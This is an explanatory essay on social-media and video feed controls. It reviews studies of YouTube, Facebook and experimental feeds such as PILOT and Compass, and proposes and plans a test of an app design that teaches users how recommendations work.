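With a feed control, a user can change one setting, see how the feed changes and revise their theory of how it works. On most feeds, the setting's effect is hard to identify because so much else changes at the same time.

The system in *PILOT* lets users see the effect of each edit they make. It stores up to 2,000 posts and ranks the same posts again by fixed rules after each edit, so any difference in the feed comes from the edit. When one participant excluded a dietary term as a keyword, the feed emptied. Switching the exclusion to match posts by meaning brought the feed back. The participant could then explain that the keyword had removed useful posts that merely mentioned the term.

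In an earlier round with seven people, three said that seeing the feed change immediately gave them confidence. This worked best with filters, which remove posts, and least well with weights, which only reorder them.

However, adding controls didn't make the feed feel more predictable. Ten people tried three versions of the system. Seven said they could predict the effect of a change in the simplest version, six in the middle one and seven in the fullest. People's uncertainty was about what a button meant in the simplest version and how their rules would combine in the fullest. The researchers asked people how predictable the feed felt but didn't test whether their predictions were right.

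A one-tap button teaches little if users can't give their reason for pressing it. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system treated this as a dislike of art and design. The fullest version helped by labelling the topics within each post, so a participant who saw a post about both podcasts and Elon Musk could ask for more of one and less of the other.

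### Do people find the controls?

The 44% figure for YouTube's "Not interested" button comes from Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. It is the share of American adults surveyed who had not known that the button existed.

Liu and colleagues also tested YouTube's buttons with 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious subject, then tried up to 40 times to get rid of the subject using a single method. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* collected data from 22,722 volunteers as they used YouTube. The last column gives Mozilla's results as Engadget reported them.

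| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Users' rating (1–5) | Cut in the subject's share of the homepage (Liu) | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 | 88% | 11% |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 | 49% | 43% |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 | 77% | 29% |
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 | 30–45% | 12% |

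The usage figures cover only people who knew about the button and had received unwanted videos, and the ratings come from people who had used it.

The results of the two tests differ most for "Not interested". The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly and watched nothing else in the meantime, while Mozilla's volunteers may have gone on watching similar videos. YouTube said in response to Mozilla, as quoted by 9to5Google, that its controls deliberately don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints. So it is reasonable but wrong to expect a subject to disappear after pressing "Not interested" once, and the label doesn't correct that mistake.

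Users' ratings put the buttons in nearly the same order as Mozilla's results, so people may have learned something from using them. But those who looked at the recommendations beside a video that was already playing could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, because none of the buttons significantly changed those recommendations in the automated test.

Facebook's users also had trouble with its settings. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) asked 75 people which of 35 settings existed. The researchers had made up 11 of them. On average, people got 23 right, one fewer than they would have by saying that all 35 existed. More confident people weren't significantly more accurate.

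The researchers also watched 36 people look for settings on their own accounts, and everyone struggled to find at least one. Ten chose to deactivate their account when the task was to delete it permanently. When the researchers led the participants through the settings, 94% changed at least one. The interviewer's presence may have encouraged these changes, but people who don't use a setting may not have found it.

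### Feeds that people can teach

Feng and colleagues propose putting the controls into the feed and treating the user as a teacher. The user gives the program examples, says what matters about them and corrects its mistakes. In one of their mock-ups, a post the user likes splits into its author, topic and hashtags, each with a plus and a minus button. They recommend that such controls be "available, but not intrusive". They didn't test the mock-ups.

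*Bonsai* (2025) let people create a feed by describing it in their own words. According to *PILOT*, *Bonsai*'s users valued the transparency but found creating a feed more work than using an ordinary one.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a ten-day test of a feed that users can teach. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users name what they want to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts". When the extension can't determine whether a video fits, it shows them a question in the feed. It also hides unwanted videos, inserts wanted ones, and simulates watching wanted videos in a background tab so that YouTube recommends more like them.

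Eight people used Compass, and seven used a plainer version with the settings on a separate page. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the other group made one refinement in total. One person in that group forgot about the plainer version, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". In the Compass feeds, 49% of videos matched something the user had asked to see more of, compared with 20% in the other group's feeds.

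For such a small study, this is good evidence that prompts in the feed lead people to adjust it. It isn't evidence that they understand the feed better, because the researchers didn't test their knowledge. Compass may even obscure how YouTube works. Someone who likes a science video and then sees more science videos could think YouTube responded to the like, when the extension inserted them. Compass shows a brief notice when it inserts videos, but users may not take it in.

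### One design for a video feed

These findings suggest how a short-video app could teach its users. Nobody has tested the following design as a whole.

When someone first opens the app, it shows six videos on different subjects. After the user watches one to the end, six new videos appear beside the old ones, and the app marks those on the same subject as the one just watched. A line underneath reads, "A program picks videos it predicts you will keep watching, based on what you and similar viewers do." The layout copies the simulated feed that let Finnish pupils see an action and its effect side by side. The line includes the program's aim because Hamilton and colleagues argue that people need to know the goals behind a process as well as its steps. People who want to relax can skip the demonstration. No one has tested whether users would remember it a week later.

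The app shows no explanations during ordinary viewing. After an odd recommendation, such as a video on an unfamiliar subject that the user immediately swipes away, it shows one line: "From your search for wedding venues on Tuesday. Forget this search?" The line appears then because surprise makes people more ready to use an explanation.

If the user presses "Not interested", the app asks whether the problem was the subject, the creator, the language or having seen the video before. The question is there because seven of the ten people in *PILOT* found that the system had wrongly inferred the reason for a reaction. YouTube already asks a follow-up question on televisions, but PPC Land mentions only two answers, "I've already watched this video" and "I don't like this video", and neither identifies a subject. Whether an app can reliably recognise surprise from a swipe is untested.

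On request, the app opens a page listing the few actions that most affected the past week's feed. The page is a summary because participants in *PILOT* liked figures about the whole feed but didn't want numbers on each post while scrolling. It also counts the followed creators whose new videos never appeared, since users can't be surprised by something they don't see. Next to each action, a preview shows which videos would leave the feed and which would replace them if the user removed that action. Two participants pointed out that knowing why a post appeared didn't tell them what a change would do. A preview is easy to produce when fixed rules select the videos, but it hasn't been tested with a large neural network that keeps learning.

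After the user changes a setting, the app re-ranks the same stored videos and shows the result: "Wedding videos in your next 50: 12 before, 2 now. Covers the whole subject. Lasts until you change it." Buttons for "more", "less" and "undo" appear beside it, because six people in *PILOT* found that their changes had gone too far. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes similar up and down buttons in a log of users' written requests. A week later, the app reports how many wedding videos actually appeared, because the earlier forecast can't show whether the change lasted. Whether people would read this follow-up is also untested.

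### What could go wrong

*The Ranking Effect* notes that platforms keep their ranking opaque partly to prevent manipulation. Knowing the general weights can help anyone who wants to promote a video, whereas an explanation such as "from your search on Tuesday" is mainly useful to the person who searched. A spammer with thousands of accounts could still collect such explanations and work out a rule, so a service has good reason to keep its spam detection secret. But secrecy doesn't prevent all manipulation, since Compass steers YouTube with simulated viewing, without access to the ranking code.

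Trade secrets are a weaker objection to this design, because it shows users the algorithm's effects and not its formula. People can predict some rankings without seeing the program, as they did when a deep-learning model ranked posts by toxicity. A competitor couldn't rebuild a recommender just by learning that one person's search had led to wedding videos. The summaries and previews reveal more, so a company might limit how many a user can request each day.

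Feng and colleagues warn that too much explanation can also overwhelm people and make their decisions worse. In *PILOT*, one person in ten said that the simplest controls interfered with reading, compared with three in ten for the middle version and five in ten for the fullest. Putting most of the detail on a separate page reduces this problem, but many people will then never see that detail.

Controls can also give users false reassurance. *The Illusion of Control* found that even controls that do nothing can make people more satisfied. The effect may be small. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a similar experiment with 762 people, estimated that offering a setting raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the original study. Participants browsed for only a minute,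 and fewer than a third of those offered the fake slider used it. A company that measures only satisfaction could still keep a useless control. Counting the videos that appear would show that the control does nothing, provided that outsiders can check the count.

The objection that controls shift responsibility onto users is harder to answer. In *The Illusion of Control*, people often blamed themselves when a feed didn't meet their expectations, even if its controls worked at random. A company with twenty settings can respond to almost any complaint by pointing to one of them. Settings also need upkeep. Quick reactions pile up as rules that no longer match what the user wants, a problem *PILOT* calls "preference debt". Since many users will never open the settings, the company must remain responsible for what the feed recommends by default. No interface can guarantee that, so it is a matter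 for company policy and the law.

### A test of success

A company could test the design by randomly assigning users to three versions of the app, all with the same ranking program. One group would keep the ordinary app, another would get the full design, and the third would get the same controls as the second, but with friendly, uninformative messages instead of explanations. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the explanations themselves make a difference.

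After a month, everyone would answer 20 questions about their own feed. In some, they would predict which of two videos the app will rank higher, and in others, whether a certain setting will at least halve the number of wedding videos in the next 50. The questions should include cases where common wrong theories lead to wrong predictions. The researchers would then run the program to find the right answers. Users would also rate their satisfaction with the feed.

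| Correct predictions, compared with the ordinary app | Satisfaction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| More | Same or higher | People learned, and the design didn't spoil the feed |
| More | Lower | People learned something they dislike, or the lessons annoyed them |
| No more | Higher | The design reassured people without teaching them |
| No more | Same or lower | The explanations didn't help |

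The test wouldn't have to be large. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 140 people per group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% correct. Asking similar questions six months later, after the company has changed the program, would show whether people had updated their theories.
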